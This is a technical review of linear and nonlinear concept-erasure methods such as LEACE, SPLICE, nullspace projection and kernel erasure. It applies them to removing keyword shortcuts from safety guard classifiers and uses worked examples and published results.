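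Many matrices satisfy this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with two values, and representations that vary in every direction, its formula reduces to:

r(x) = x − c × s(x), where s(x) = cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

Here c is Cov(x, k), μ is the average representation, and Σ is the covariance matrix of x. Up to scale, s(x) is the best linear estimate of whether the text contains the keyword. LEACE thus estimates how much of the keyword is present in each representation and subtracts that amount along c.

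The factor Σ⁻¹ lets LEACE change the data less than deleting a direction would. *LEACE* gives an example with two numbers. The first, x₁, is 1 or −1 at random and is independent of the concept k, which is also 1 or −1. The second, x₂, is x₁ + k. Only x₂ correlates with the concept, so an ordinary perpendicular projection sets x₂ to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces x₂ with x₁, for an average squared change of 1. Both methods remove the concept, but LEACE uses the correlation between the two numbers to preserve the part of x₂ that is unrelated to k.

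### What happened to the profession classifier

*LEACE* tested the method on BERT's representations of the biographies. The results depend heavily on whether the profession classifier is adapted to the edited vectors.

| Method | Profession classifier | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Left as it was | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE | Retrained after erasure | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |
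| Iterative nullspace projection | Retrained after erasure | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

With the old classifier, LEACE more than halved the gap but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Retraining the classifier recovered 0.8 points of accuracy but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap.

LEACE still met its guarantee, which is that the average vectors of men and women are equal over all professions together. Within a single profession, such as surgery, the averages for men and women can still differ, and a retrained classifier can use that difference. Iterative nullspace projection kept the gap low even with retraining, possibly because Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender within professions. But the method also removed hundreds of directions instead of one, which by itself could explain both the smaller gap and the greater loss of accuracy.

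The same thing could happen with a safety probe. If an engineer erases a keyword and then retrains the probe, accuracy may recover partly because the shortcut has come back.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

LEACE can also edit a whole network through a procedure called concept scrubbing. Starting at the first layer, the procedure fits an eraser to the representations, applies it, and passes the edited vectors to the next layer, where it fits another. The order matters because each edit changes what the later layers compute, so erasers fitted separately to the original network's layers might no longer match the vectors they receive.

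*LEACE* tried this on older language models, erasing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). The table gives each model's error at predicting text, in bits per byte. The control removed the same number of random directions. The comparison method, spectral attribute removal, uses perpendicular projections. The last row gives the error from guessing words by their overall frequency, without context.

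| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Word frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the large increase with LEACE is good evidence that these models use part-of-speech information. Spectral attribute removal removed the same information but did much more damage, so someone using only that method would have overestimated the importance of grammar.

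The Pythia result calls for caution because the scrubbed model did worse than a guess from word frequencies. A model that had only lost information could still use those frequencies, so Pythia's later layers were probably making confident mistakes on vectors unlike any in training. Scrubbing also made the vectors at some layers grow until the output failed, and this growth had to be corrected. It occurred because LEACE's projections, unlike perpendicular ones, can lengthen a vector.

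A guard model is a network of this kind, so scrubbing is the natural way to apply linear erasure throughout it. However, the nonlinear layers between the edits may still recover the keyword. *LEACE* calls for experiments on concepts much narrower than parts of speech, and a short list of violent words would be one such concept.

### Protecting the task label

LEACE keeps the total change small without regard to what the representation is for. If the keyword and harm go together, the direction it removes can carry much of the harm signal. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition to protect that signal. Their method, SPLICE, looks for the matrix P that changes the representations least while satisfying both:

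P × Cov(x, k) = 0

P × Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The first condition is linear guardedness, as before, and the second is that the covariance with the task label stays exactly the same. Later work, including *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), calls the method SPLINCE.

A linear map can delete the keyword direction and preserve the harm direction as long as the two are not the same, but it must stretch some vectors more as the directions get closer. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6 and about 7 at ρ = 0.99.

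Holsteg and colleagues tested SPLICE on one profession, professor, and varied how often professors were men and non-professors were women. When this pattern held for 90% of the training data, LEACE kept 7% of the squared size of the covariance with the profession, and spectral attribute removal kept 0.1%. SPLICE keeps all of it by construction. They then retrained a classifier and tested it on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. SPLICE's advantage over the other two methods, in both average and worst-group accuracy, grew as the association in the training data got stronger.

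A second experiment was closer to a guard model's work. The classifier had to detect toxic comments after the comment's language (English, German or French) was erased. When toxicity and language were most strongly associated, 1,500 of the 1,666 toxic training comments were in English. SPLICE again did better as the association grew.

### When the choice of projection makes no difference

These gains are surprising given a theorem in the same paper. If two projections have the same kernel, linear classifiers retrained after each will make exactly the same predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimum and includes no penalty on large weights (regularisation).

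LEACE, SPLICE and full spectral attribute removal leave a linear classifier the same information because their projections have the same kernel. A projection makes two texts indistinguishable when the difference between their vectors lies in its kernel, so projections with the same kernel make the same texts indistinguishable. An invertible linear map turns the output of one such projection into the output of another, and retraining the classifier can absorb that map into its weights.

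The choice still matters in two cases:

- If the engineer retrains with regularisation, a signal that the projection has shrunk needs larger weights, and the penalty discourages them.
- If the engineer does not retrain, the old weights meet different vectors and give different scores.

SPLICE could do better in the experiments on professors and toxic comments because they used regularisation. When Holsteg and colleagues made the penalty very weak on the biographies, the differences between the methods vanished, as the theorem predicts. SPLICE's advantage under regularisation came from presenting the harm or profession signal at a convenient scale, not from preserving information that LEACE had destroyed.

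There was little advantage with all 28 professions, where gender and profession are less strongly associated. Holsteg and colleagues used a BERT model they had fine-tuned for the task and reported the gap in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, not retrained | Gap, not retrained | Accuracy, retrained | Gap, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 81.3% | 14.2 | 81.6% | 14.2 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 78.4% | 13.3 | 81.5% | 12.9 |
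| LEACE | 81.1% | 12.1 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| SPLICE | 81.1% | 12.4 | 81.6% | 13.3 |

None of the methods reduced the gap by much. Linear erasure looked far more effective in the earlier test on BERT without fine-tuning, so its benefit may depend on how the network learned to represent the task.

People don't normally retrain the last layer of a language model. Holsteg and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how strongly the profession's gender stereotype and factual gender, as in "waitress", each influenced whether the next word was "he" or "she". They tried to erase the influence of the stereotype and preserve that of factual gender. In the table, 1 means no influence, and 3.59 means that a one-point rise in the score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59.

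| Method | Stereotype, Llama 2 7B | Fact, Llama 2 7B | Stereotype, Llama 3 8B | Fact, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Spectral attribute removal | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept more of the influence of facts than the others did. But preserving a covariance does not guarantee that a model's behaviour stays the same. On Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the influence of facts well above its original level, to 78.17 when Holsteg and colleagues edited the last nine layers. In another test, where models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, SPLICE performed worse as they edited more layers. SPLICE therefore seems better suited to a probe or a final layer than to the inside of a guard model.

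### A worked example with a keyword

A small example shows what these methods do when a keyword and harm go together. Let k be 1 if a text contains the keyword and −1 if not, and let y be 1 if it is harmful and −1 if it is safe. Half the texts contain the keyword, half are harmful, and k and y agree in 80% of texts. The representation has two numbers:

x₁ = k + noise

x₂ = y + noise

The noise in each is independent of everything else. An ideal eraser would discard x₁ and keep x₂, which contains all the useful information about harm.

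Marginal linear erasure instead removes the direction given by each feature's covariance with k. This covariance is 1 for x₁. For x₂, it is the average of y × k, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The eraser therefore removes the direction (1, 0.6), and the only linear combination that survives, apart from rescaling, is x₂ − 0.6x₁. Substituting the values of k and y gives its average in each group. For example, harmful texts with the keyword average 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

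| Group | Share of texts | Average of x₂ − 0.6x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, keyword | 40% | 0.4 |
| Harmful, no keyword | 10% | 1.6 |
| Safe, keyword | 10% | −1.6 |
| Safe, no keyword | 40% | −0.4 |

Four fifths of the texts with the keyword are harmful, so their average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0. The texts without the keyword have the same average, 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0, so the erasure has met its own standard.

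Yet a nonlinear probe can still recover k almost perfectly if there is little noise. From lowest to highest, the four groups are keyword, no keyword, keyword, no keyword, so the probe only has to check which of the four values a text is near.

Even a single threshold at zero gets k right for 80% of texts. This is consistent with linear guardedness, because the guarantee concerns training loss, not accuracy. The threshold is right for texts at 0.4 and −0.4 and wrong for texts at 1.6 and −1.6. The errors are a quarter as common as the correct predictions but four times as far from the threshold, and a convex loss penalises them enough to cancel the gain. A linear probe trained in the usual way would therefore make the same guess for every text and fail to detect k.

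After erasure, the keyword also has a negative weight in the harm classifier's score, so it counts as evidence of safety. Among harmful texts, those with the keyword score 0.4 and those without it score 1.6. This happens because the eraser must cancel the part of x₂ that correlates with the keyword, and it can only do so by subtracting some of x₁. A guard model edited this way could become more lenient towards a request because it contained "kill".

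The Llama results may show a mild version of this. After erasure, the influence of stereotypes was slightly below 1 in all the models, so a male stereotype made "he" a little less likely once factual gender was taken into account.

SPLICE doesn't solve the problem, because it has to remove the same direction. The covariance of x with y is (0.6, 1), and restoring it means dividing x₂ − 0.6x₁ by 0.64. The average scores become 0.625, 2.5, −2.5 and −0.625. This restores the covariance with harm, but the groups stay in the same order and the keyword still counts as evidence of safety.

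### Erasing the keyword within each label

Conditional erasure compares texts with the same harm label. Among harmful texts, the average representation is (1, 1) with the keyword and (−1, 1) without it. Among safe texts, the averages are (1, −1) and (−1, −1). The difference is (2, 0) in both cases, so the eraser removes x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged.

The table compares the error rates of a linear classifier, fitted by least squares, when the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

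| Group | No erasure | Marginal erasure | Conditional erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, keyword | 1.1% | 24.6% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, no keyword | 5.1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Safe, keyword | 5.1% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Safe, no keyword | 1.1% | 24.6% | 2.3% |
| All texts | 1.9% | 19.8% | 2.3% |

Without erasure, the classifier relies mildly on the keyword as a shortcut, and its error rate is highest where the keyword is misleading. Conditional erasure raises worst-group accuracy from 94.9% to 97.7% and lowers overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Marginal erasure lowers worst-group accuracy to 75.4%. It fails on the texts where the keyword and label agree, which are the most common.

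After conditional erasure, an observer can still predict the keyword with close to 80% accuracy, because x₂ reveals the harm label. Removing both (1, 0.6) and (1, 0) would satisfy both the marginal and the conditional requirement, but these two directions span the whole plane, so nothing would be left. This is an instance of the conflict that He and colleagues proved in general.

Their analysis also shows where the harm signal gets caught up in marginal erasure. When the keyword has the same effect on the representation in harmful and safe texts, as it does here:

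marginal keyword direction = within-label keyword direction + β × harm direction

The number β is the probability that a text is harmful when it contains the keyword, minus the probability when it doesn't. In the example β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the formula gives (2, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 2) = (2, 1.2), which is the direction (1, 0.6) again. If β were zero, marginal and conditional erasure would remove the same direction. An engineer could therefore get the right eraser in this example by fitting it to data with equal numbers of texts in all four groups.

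The same quantity limits how well an observer can detect the keyword from the harm label alone. He and colleagues measure detection by the probability that a random text with the keyword gets a higher score than a random text without it, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. An observer who sees only the label can reach at most (1 + |β|)/2, or 0.8 in the example. If a keyword probe exceeds that limit on new texts, the representation must contain keyword information beyond the harm label. A lower result does not rule this out, because the probe may be weak or the extra information may be detectable only among texts with the same label.

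*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) performs conditional erasure by fitting a separate LEACE eraser for each value of the task label. A guard model could not choose between these erasers for a new prompt, because the label is what it has to predict. He et al. avoid this problem with a single projection that removes the differences within every task label. The engineer needs the task and concept labels to fit this projection, but not to apply it.

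They tested the conditional version of LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and on the chest X-rays. Ordinary LEACE left the unwanted attribute detectable among images with the same task label in all four networks they used on the photographs. On the X-rays, the conditional version recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and kept the leak within a preset margin of LEACE's. On the photographs, it helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated, as the formula with β suggests.

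Any fixed eraser also depends on the network staying the same. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* notes that if the network continues to train, it can move the unwanted information into directions that the eraser does not remove. An engineer would therefore have to refit a keyword eraser and the probe behind it whenever the underlying chatbot changed.

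### What the final verdict can reveal

Users of a guard model see only the model's verdict. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines whether a verdict can reveal a concept that an eraser has hidden from linear classifiers in the model's representation.

Under certain assumptions, a verdict with two values cannot reveal the keyword. Suppose the verdict depends on whether a linear score exceeds a threshold. If the verdict revealed the keyword, that threshold would already be a linear keyword detector, which contradicts the assumption that none exists. Because the proof applies to classifiers that round their confidence to one of two values, it requires the keyword to be hidden from thresholds as well as from the smooth losses used in training.

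In the worked example, marginal erasure gives zero covariance, but the threshold at zero still identifies the keyword 80% of the time, so the assumption fails and the verdict still depends on the keyword. A related result uses the accuracy of linear classifiers to limit this dependence. If half the texts contain the keyword, and no linear classifier beats chance at detecting it by more than some margin, then a linear guard's flag rates for texts with and without the keyword differ by at most twice that margin. In the example with little noise, the margin is 30 points and the flag rates are 80% and 20%, so the difference of 60 points equals the maximum.

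This result limits differences only in overall flag rates. Flag rates could still differ among texts with the same harm label, which would reveal a shortcut.

Verdicts with more than two values can reveal whether a keyword was present even if no linear threshold detects it. Suppose representations lie in the four quarters of a plane, and the keyword is present in the top right and bottom left but absent in the other two. If the texts are spread suitably over the quarters, no straight line helps to separate the two groups. But a classifier with four output labels can assign one to each quarter, so the label reveals whether the keyword was present. Each boundary between two labels is straight, but the choice among four labels combines several boundaries and is not linear.

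*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* tested this on the biographies, after erasing gender with a method that trains a linear gender classifier and a projection against each other. In 15 tests with random pairs of professions, the profession classifier's predictions revealed very little about gender. When the experimenters trained a classifier to leak gender through its output labels, four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost completely. Those labels no longer stood for professions, so this result shows how much a linear classifier could reveal but doesn't measure the leakage from an ordinary one.

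Many guard models output more than "safe" or "harmful". Qwen3Guard has a middle category, and others name the type of harm. In the worked example, a guard could sort the score x₂ − 0.6x₁ into four levels of severity, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. If there was little noise, the level would show almost perfectly whether a text contained the keyword. The guard would also rate harmful texts without the keyword as more severe than harmful texts with it.

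## Erasing negation words from an inference classifier

A word like "no" can decide whether one sentence contradicts another, so negation is a closer analogue than gender to the violent words that guard models react to. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tried to erase negation from RoBERTa, a language model much smaller and older than current guard models. The core of their argument is geometric and does not depend on model size.

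The classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis from the MultiNLI dataset and predicts whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. In this dataset, the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" correlate with contradiction, so a classifier can learn to predict contradiction whenever one of them appears. Contradiction replaces the harm label y, and the presence of a negation word replaces the keyword label k.

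Kumar and colleagues built versions of the data with different values of κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree. They agree when a contradiction contains a negation word or a non-contradiction lacks one. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 every contradiction contains a negation word and no non-contradiction does.

### Why a negation probe also picks up contradiction

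Iterative nullspace projection trains a probe for negation, then removes the direction the probe uses. This works as intended only if the direction represents only negation. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can represent more, even under very favourable conditions. In their Lemma 3.1, negation and contradiction have separate features, and the negation features alone identify every text with a negation word. The probe therefore gains no accuracy from the contradiction features, but it still gives them some weight.

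The probe uses contradiction features because they can widen the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest text. If negation and contradiction go together in the texts nearest the boundary, tilting the boundary towards the contradiction features moves those texts further from it. The lemma assumes a probe with the largest possible margin, which ordinary training approaches if it runs long enough on perfectly separable data.

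We can illustrate the effect by describing each text with two numbers. The first, n, is positive if the text contains a negation word, and the second, c, is positive if the text is a contradiction.

| Text | n | c | Distance from boundary, probe using n | Distance from boundary, probe using n + c | c after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation, small n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
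| Contradiction, negation, large n | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1 |
| Contradiction, no negation | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Not a contradiction, negation | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | −2 |
| Not a contradiction, no negation, small n | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Not a contradiction, no negation, large n | −3 | −1 | 3 | 2.83 | 1 |

Both probes detect negation perfectly. The probe that uses only n has a margin of 1, and the one that gives n and c equal weight has a margin of 1.41, the largest any straight boundary can achieve here. Training for the largest margin therefore produces the second probe.

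The same proof works with the roles reversed, so a contradiction classifier can give weight to negation even if the contradiction features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Likewise, a guard model could learn a keyword shortcut even if its representation already contained everything it needed to recognise harm.

### From mixed features to no features

Removing the direction n + c replaces c with (c − n)/2, as shown in the last column of the table. Suppose the original contradiction classifier used only c, with a threshold at zero, and so had no negation shortcut. After one projection, the same classifier gets two texts right and two wrong, and the other two fall on its boundary. The two it gets right are those where negation and contradiction disagree, because negation now counts as evidence against contradiction. The erasure has made the classifier depend on negation, which it had previously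 ignored, an effect that Kumar and colleagues call mixing.

The next probe can still detect negation in four of the six texts from the one remaining direction. Removing that direction too leaves every text at the same point. A larger representation has more directions to lose, but no later projection can restore what an earlier one removed. Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can destroy all the task information. In the most extreme case, the first probe puts all its weight on the contradiction features, so the first projection damages only those features and leaves negation untouched.

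### A classifier with no shortcut to remove

To test whether this happens in a real network, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa only on examples without negation words, so it could not learn that such words predict contradiction. They then froze the classifier and applied nullspace projection, using data with and without negation. Because this classifier had no shortcut to remove, a good eraser should hardly affect it.

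The classifier fell to random guessing within about 20 rounds at every κ above 0.5. This version of RoBERTa represents a text with 768 numbers, so the projections had by then removed less than 3% of the directions.

Some loss would be reasonable, since "no" and "never" affect a sentence's meaning, and a classifier may need them even if it doesn't use them as a shortcut. But the words to erase were the same in each case and only their correlation with the label differed, so that loss should also appear at κ = 0.5, where the classifier did not collapse.

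The first probe's accuracy helps explain the collapse. At κ = 0.5 it was right about half the time, so it had found no negation information. At higher values its accuracy rose in proportion to κ, which suggests it was predicting negation from the contradiction features. The projection then removed those features. Kumar and colleagues trained each probe for only one pass through the data, so a better-trained probe might have found some negation information, but the projections were based on these probes.

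Erasure also reduced the accuracy of two clean tweet classifiers. One detected whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the erased concept was the author's gender. The other detected sentiment, and the erased concept was the author's race. Both ended below 60% accuracy when the concept correlated with the task. Retraining the final classifier after each round reduced the loss, but accuracy still fell by more than 20% when κ was above 0.8.

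Nullspace projection did far less harm to profession classification on the biographies, possibly because Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender probe within a single profession and retrained the profession classifier afterwards.

### Stopping before accuracy falls

Mixing can begin before task accuracy starts to drop, so an engineer who stops at the first drop to avoid the collapse may still get some mixing. Kumar and colleagues showed this with Synthetic-Text, a dataset of artificial sentences. The task is to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to erase is sentence length, which they increased by adding the word "pad" ten times. They could change the length alone, so they could directly measure its effect on the classifier's verdict.

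They again started with a clean classifier. At κ = 0.8, its accuracy first dropped in the seventh round of projection. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure, so stopping there would have left the classifier more reliant on length. When they retrained the classifier after each round, accuracy first dropped in the ninth round, and the shift was about 10 points.

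### The spuriousness score

In natural text, one can rarely change a concept without changing something else. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a score based on the minority group, the texts where the concept and the task label don't match. For a guard model, these would be safe prompts with "kill" and harmful prompts without it.

spuriousness score = | 1 − (classifier's accuracy on the minority group) / (clean classifier's accuracy on the minority group) |

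Suppose a clean guard model classifies 80% of the minority group correctly. A guard model that classifies 60% correctly has a score of |1 − 60/80| = 0.25, and one that matches the clean model has a score of 0. If erasure overcorrects, so that "kill" counts as evidence of safety, accuracy on the minority group might rise to 90%. Overcorrection would then also raise the score above 0, to |1 − 90/80| = 0.125.

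However, reliance on a shortcut and general damage can produce the same score. A guard model with 60% accuracy on the minority group and 95% on the rest scores 0.25, and so does one with 60% accuracy everywhere. The first probably relies on the keyword, while the second has become a poor classifier. Telling them apart requires the accuracy on the remaining texts.

On Synthetic-Text, the score correlated well with the direct measure of reliance (0.83 and 0.95 in two experiments). Judging from the reported p-values, each experiment had only about six data points, so this is modest support.

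### Hiding the concept during training

Adversarial removal tries to keep a concept out of the representation while the network is still learning. It trains three parts together: an encoder, which computes the representation, a task classifier, and a probe for the concept. The probe tries to predict negation from the representation, while training adjusts the encoder to reduce

task loss − λ × probe loss

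A low value means the task is easy and the probe does badly. The number λ sets how much weight hiding the concept gets.

In practice, engineers insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the probe. Networks learn from gradients, which are computed backwards from the loss and determine how each weight changes. The layer passes the encoder's representation forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on the way back. Training therefore improves the probe's ability to detect negation while pushing the encoder to make negation harder to detect.

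But a classifier's verdict can still depend on negation even when a probe can't detect it. Suppose the encoder reduces n and c to a single number, where n is 1 for a text with negation and −1 for one without. Of four texts, the two contradictions have (n, c) = (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and the other two have (−1, −1) and (1, −3). An ideal encoder would output c, which gives the task classifier a margin of 1. An encoder that outputs (n + c)/√2 increases the margin to 1.41, because it gives both contradictions 1.41 and both other texts −1.41. A probe cannot recover negation from this output, since each value covers one text with negation and one without. Yet removing the negation from the first text, which changes n from 1 to −1, would reduce its output to zero, and the classifier could no longer decide.

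Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under certain assumptions, an encoder that depends on the concept can match the ideal encoder's probe accuracy and still do better on the combined training objective. Training that started from the ideal encoder would then move away from it.

Adversarial removal lowered spuriousness scores on MultiNLI compared with ordinary training, but the scores remained well above zero for every λ from 0.00001 to 2. On the tweets, it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues started with a clean MultiNLI classifier, adversarial training made it rely on negation. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced the problem on Synthetic-Text.

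### Probe accuracy equal to the label correlation

After adversarial training on MultiNLI, the negation probe's accuracy fell to around κ and stopped there. This doesn't show that erasure failed, because the contradiction label alone predicts negation with accuracy κ, so even a perfectly clean representation would give the same result.

A probe accuracy of κ does not show that the erasure succeeded either. Suppose κ is 0.8 and the representation also contains a faint trace of negation that is right 70% of the time. When the trace and the contradiction label disagree, the label is more likely to be right, so the most accurate probe always follows the label. Its accuracy is 80% with or without the trace, but a contradiction classifier could still use the trace as a shortcut.

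The difference shows up if we test only on contradictions, half with negation and half without. A probe for negation could use the trace to reach 70% accuracy, compared with 50% on a clean representation.

### Task accuracy after erasure

Amnesic probing removes a concept and treats a fall in task accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. This inference can fail. The clean classifiers had never learned to use negation words as a shortcut, but their accuracy still collapsed when that concept was erased. The collapse alone would have suggested that RoBERTa was relying heavily on negation words.

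Comparing the result with the removal of random directions would not reveal the mistake. Random directions rarely contain much information about contradiction, but the directions that a negation probe finds may contain a lot. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which erased negation from BERT with LEACE, used a control with this limitation. Random erasures of matching strength had almost no effect, which rules out generic damage but not the loss of correlated features. The study also ran 11 checks that the erasure was specific to its target, and eight passed. One of the failures involved a task so easy for BERT that a drop would have been hard to detect.

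As a second control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the erased concept and measured how far its performance recovered. After they had erased grammatical relations from BERT, supplying these labels brought word-prediction accuracy to 96.6% with LEACE but only 87.1% with nullspace projection, which suggests that nullspace projection had also destroyed other information. The control is less informative if the concept predicts the task label. At κ = 0.8, the negation label alone is enough to classify 80% of examples correctly, so restoring it could greatly improve the accuracy of a classifier that had never used negation.

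The choice of eraser can also change the conclusion about where a network uses a concept. *LEACE* repeated the original amnesic probing experiment on parts of speech in BERT, editing one layer at a time. Nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE removed 17 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

It is also unsafe to infer from unchanged accuracy that a model doesn't use the erased information. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed information about the relations between words from a model whose inference task depended on them. Probes could no longer find the information, but accuracy on the task did not fall. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a network may hold the same information in several forms or reach the same answer by another route. A guard model whose verdicts stay the same after keyword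 erasure might therefore still be using the keyword.

### Which later methods avoid the problem

LEACE uses averages to calculate the direction it removes, rather than training a probe, so a few texts near a boundary cannot tilt that direction as they do in Lemma 3.1. On the six texts in the table, LEACE would remove the direction (7, 1) instead of (1, 1), and the original contradiction classifier would still get all six right. But the averages reflect the correlation between the concept and the task, so the direction tilts further as κ rises.

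Holstege, Wouters and colleagues repeated the clean-classifier check on MultiNLI with BERT in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023). Their shortcut was "!!" at the end of the hypothesis. Unlike negation, "!!" has nothing to do with contradiction, so a perfect eraser should not reduce accuracy. Nullspace projection, LEACE and an adversarially trained projection all reduced it, and the drop was larger when the correlation was stronger.

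Only joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method introduced in the paper, caused no loss. JSE fits one classifier for the shortcut and another for the task at the same time, and forces their directions to be perpendicular. It treats a direction as part of the shortcut only if it predicts the shortcut better than it predicts the task label.

Holstege and colleagues also tested classifiers that could have learned the shortcut from their training data. For the results below, "!!" matched the contradiction label 90% of the time in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. They retrained the final classifier after each erasure.

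| Test group | No erasure | Nullspace projection | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, "!!" | 96.1% | 54.5% | 68.1% | 88.2% |
| Contradiction, no "!!" | 52.1% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 63.4% |
| Not a contradiction, "!!" | 51.8% | 58.3% | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Not a contradiction, no "!!" | 97.1% | 56.5% | 69.4% | 93.9% |
| Average | 74.3% | 55.0% | 79.8% | 79.9% |

Without erasure, the classifier does well only where the punctuation agrees with the label. LEACE reverses the pattern, so "!!" now counts as evidence against contradiction. BERT thus shows the same overcorrection as the worked example with a keyword. JSE leaves part of the original shortcut in place. Its average is almost the same as LEACE's and its weakest group is slightly worse, so it is not clearly better here, despite its success with clean classifiers. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two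 concepts overlap in BERT's representation.

Nullspace projection greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, but only when the punctuation was strongly correlated with the label. Average accuracy was 83.9% when the punctuation matched the label 70% of the time, and 66.6% when it matched 80% of the time. In the 70% case, accuracy in each group was close to that without erasure, so the method had probably removed very little of the shortcut.

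JSE also gives up a theoretical guarantee, linear guardedness, to keep more task information, as Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters point out in their later paper on SPLICE. SPLICE restores that guarantee but can overcorrect as LEACE does.

Conditional erasure deals with the correlation more directly, by comparing only texts with the same label. Kumar and colleagues used the same idea when they trained a clean reference probe only on texts with one value of the task label. To remove a shortcut from a classifier, however, they suggest changing the training data. An engineer would write pairs of texts that differ only in the shortcut and train the network to represent both texts in a pair alike. This should preserve the task information if the pairs are good, but it removes only the aspects of the shortcut that the pairs cover.

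More recent tests measure the damage to correlated features separately. *MANCE* (2026) erases attributes such as "male" from representations of face photographs, then checks the five other attributes most correlated with the erased one and the five least correlated. If erasure damages the most correlated attributes much more than the least correlated, the method is removing them along with its target.

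Some of that damage is unavoidable, even for a nonlinear eraser. Simai and colleagues gradually strengthened the dependence between a concept and one useful feature in simulated data. Their nonlinear method kept the concept unpredictable throughout and preserved the unrelated features almost perfectly, but it lost more of the useful feature as the dependence grew.

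## Nonlinear erasure and what it costs

Linear erasure equalises only the average representations of texts with and without a keyword, while nonlinear guardedness requires the whole distribution of r(x) to be the same for both groups. Several methods now come close to this on standard datasets, but they lose useful information, especially when the concept and the task are correlated.

### Linear erasure in a kernel space

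One approach is to compute nonlinear features of x, such as the squares and products of its entries, and then erase the concept linearly from those features. A kernel makes this practical. It measures the similarity of two vectors as the dot product of their nonlinear features, without computing each feature. An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore work with a huge or even infinite number of features.

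Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried nonlinear erasure of gender from GloVe word vectors and BERT representations. After ordinary linear erasure, a kernel classifier still identified gender with over 99% accuracy. Erasing gender in the kernel's feature space prevented classifiers that used the same kernel from identifying it, but other nonlinear classifiers still could.

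For example, suppose a representation is a single number x, and the features are x and x². In texts with the keyword, x is 1 or −1, equally often. In the other texts, x is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2, equally often. In both groups, x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so no linear classifier on these features can beat a constant guess on any of the usual training losses. But x² is always 1 with the keyword and 0 or 4 without it, so a classifier that checks whether x² is close to 1 never makes a mistake.

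A richer kernel doesn't automatically solve this. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, and if both groups of erased vectors had the same average on every feature, their distributions would be identical. But the kernel method edits the features of the original vector, and the edited features usually don't correspond to any actual vector. Ravfogel and colleagues had to train a neural network to find vectors whose features roughly matched the edited ones. Later methods instead compute the kernel on the erased vectors.

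### KRaM and LEOPARD

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) introduced an intermediate step, KRaM, in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*. KRaM trains a network to push apart the representations of texts that share a concept label while keeping the total volume of the representations roughly constant. The distance between two texts' representations then becomes a weaker indicator of whether the texts share the concept. An earlier method, FaRM, works similarly.

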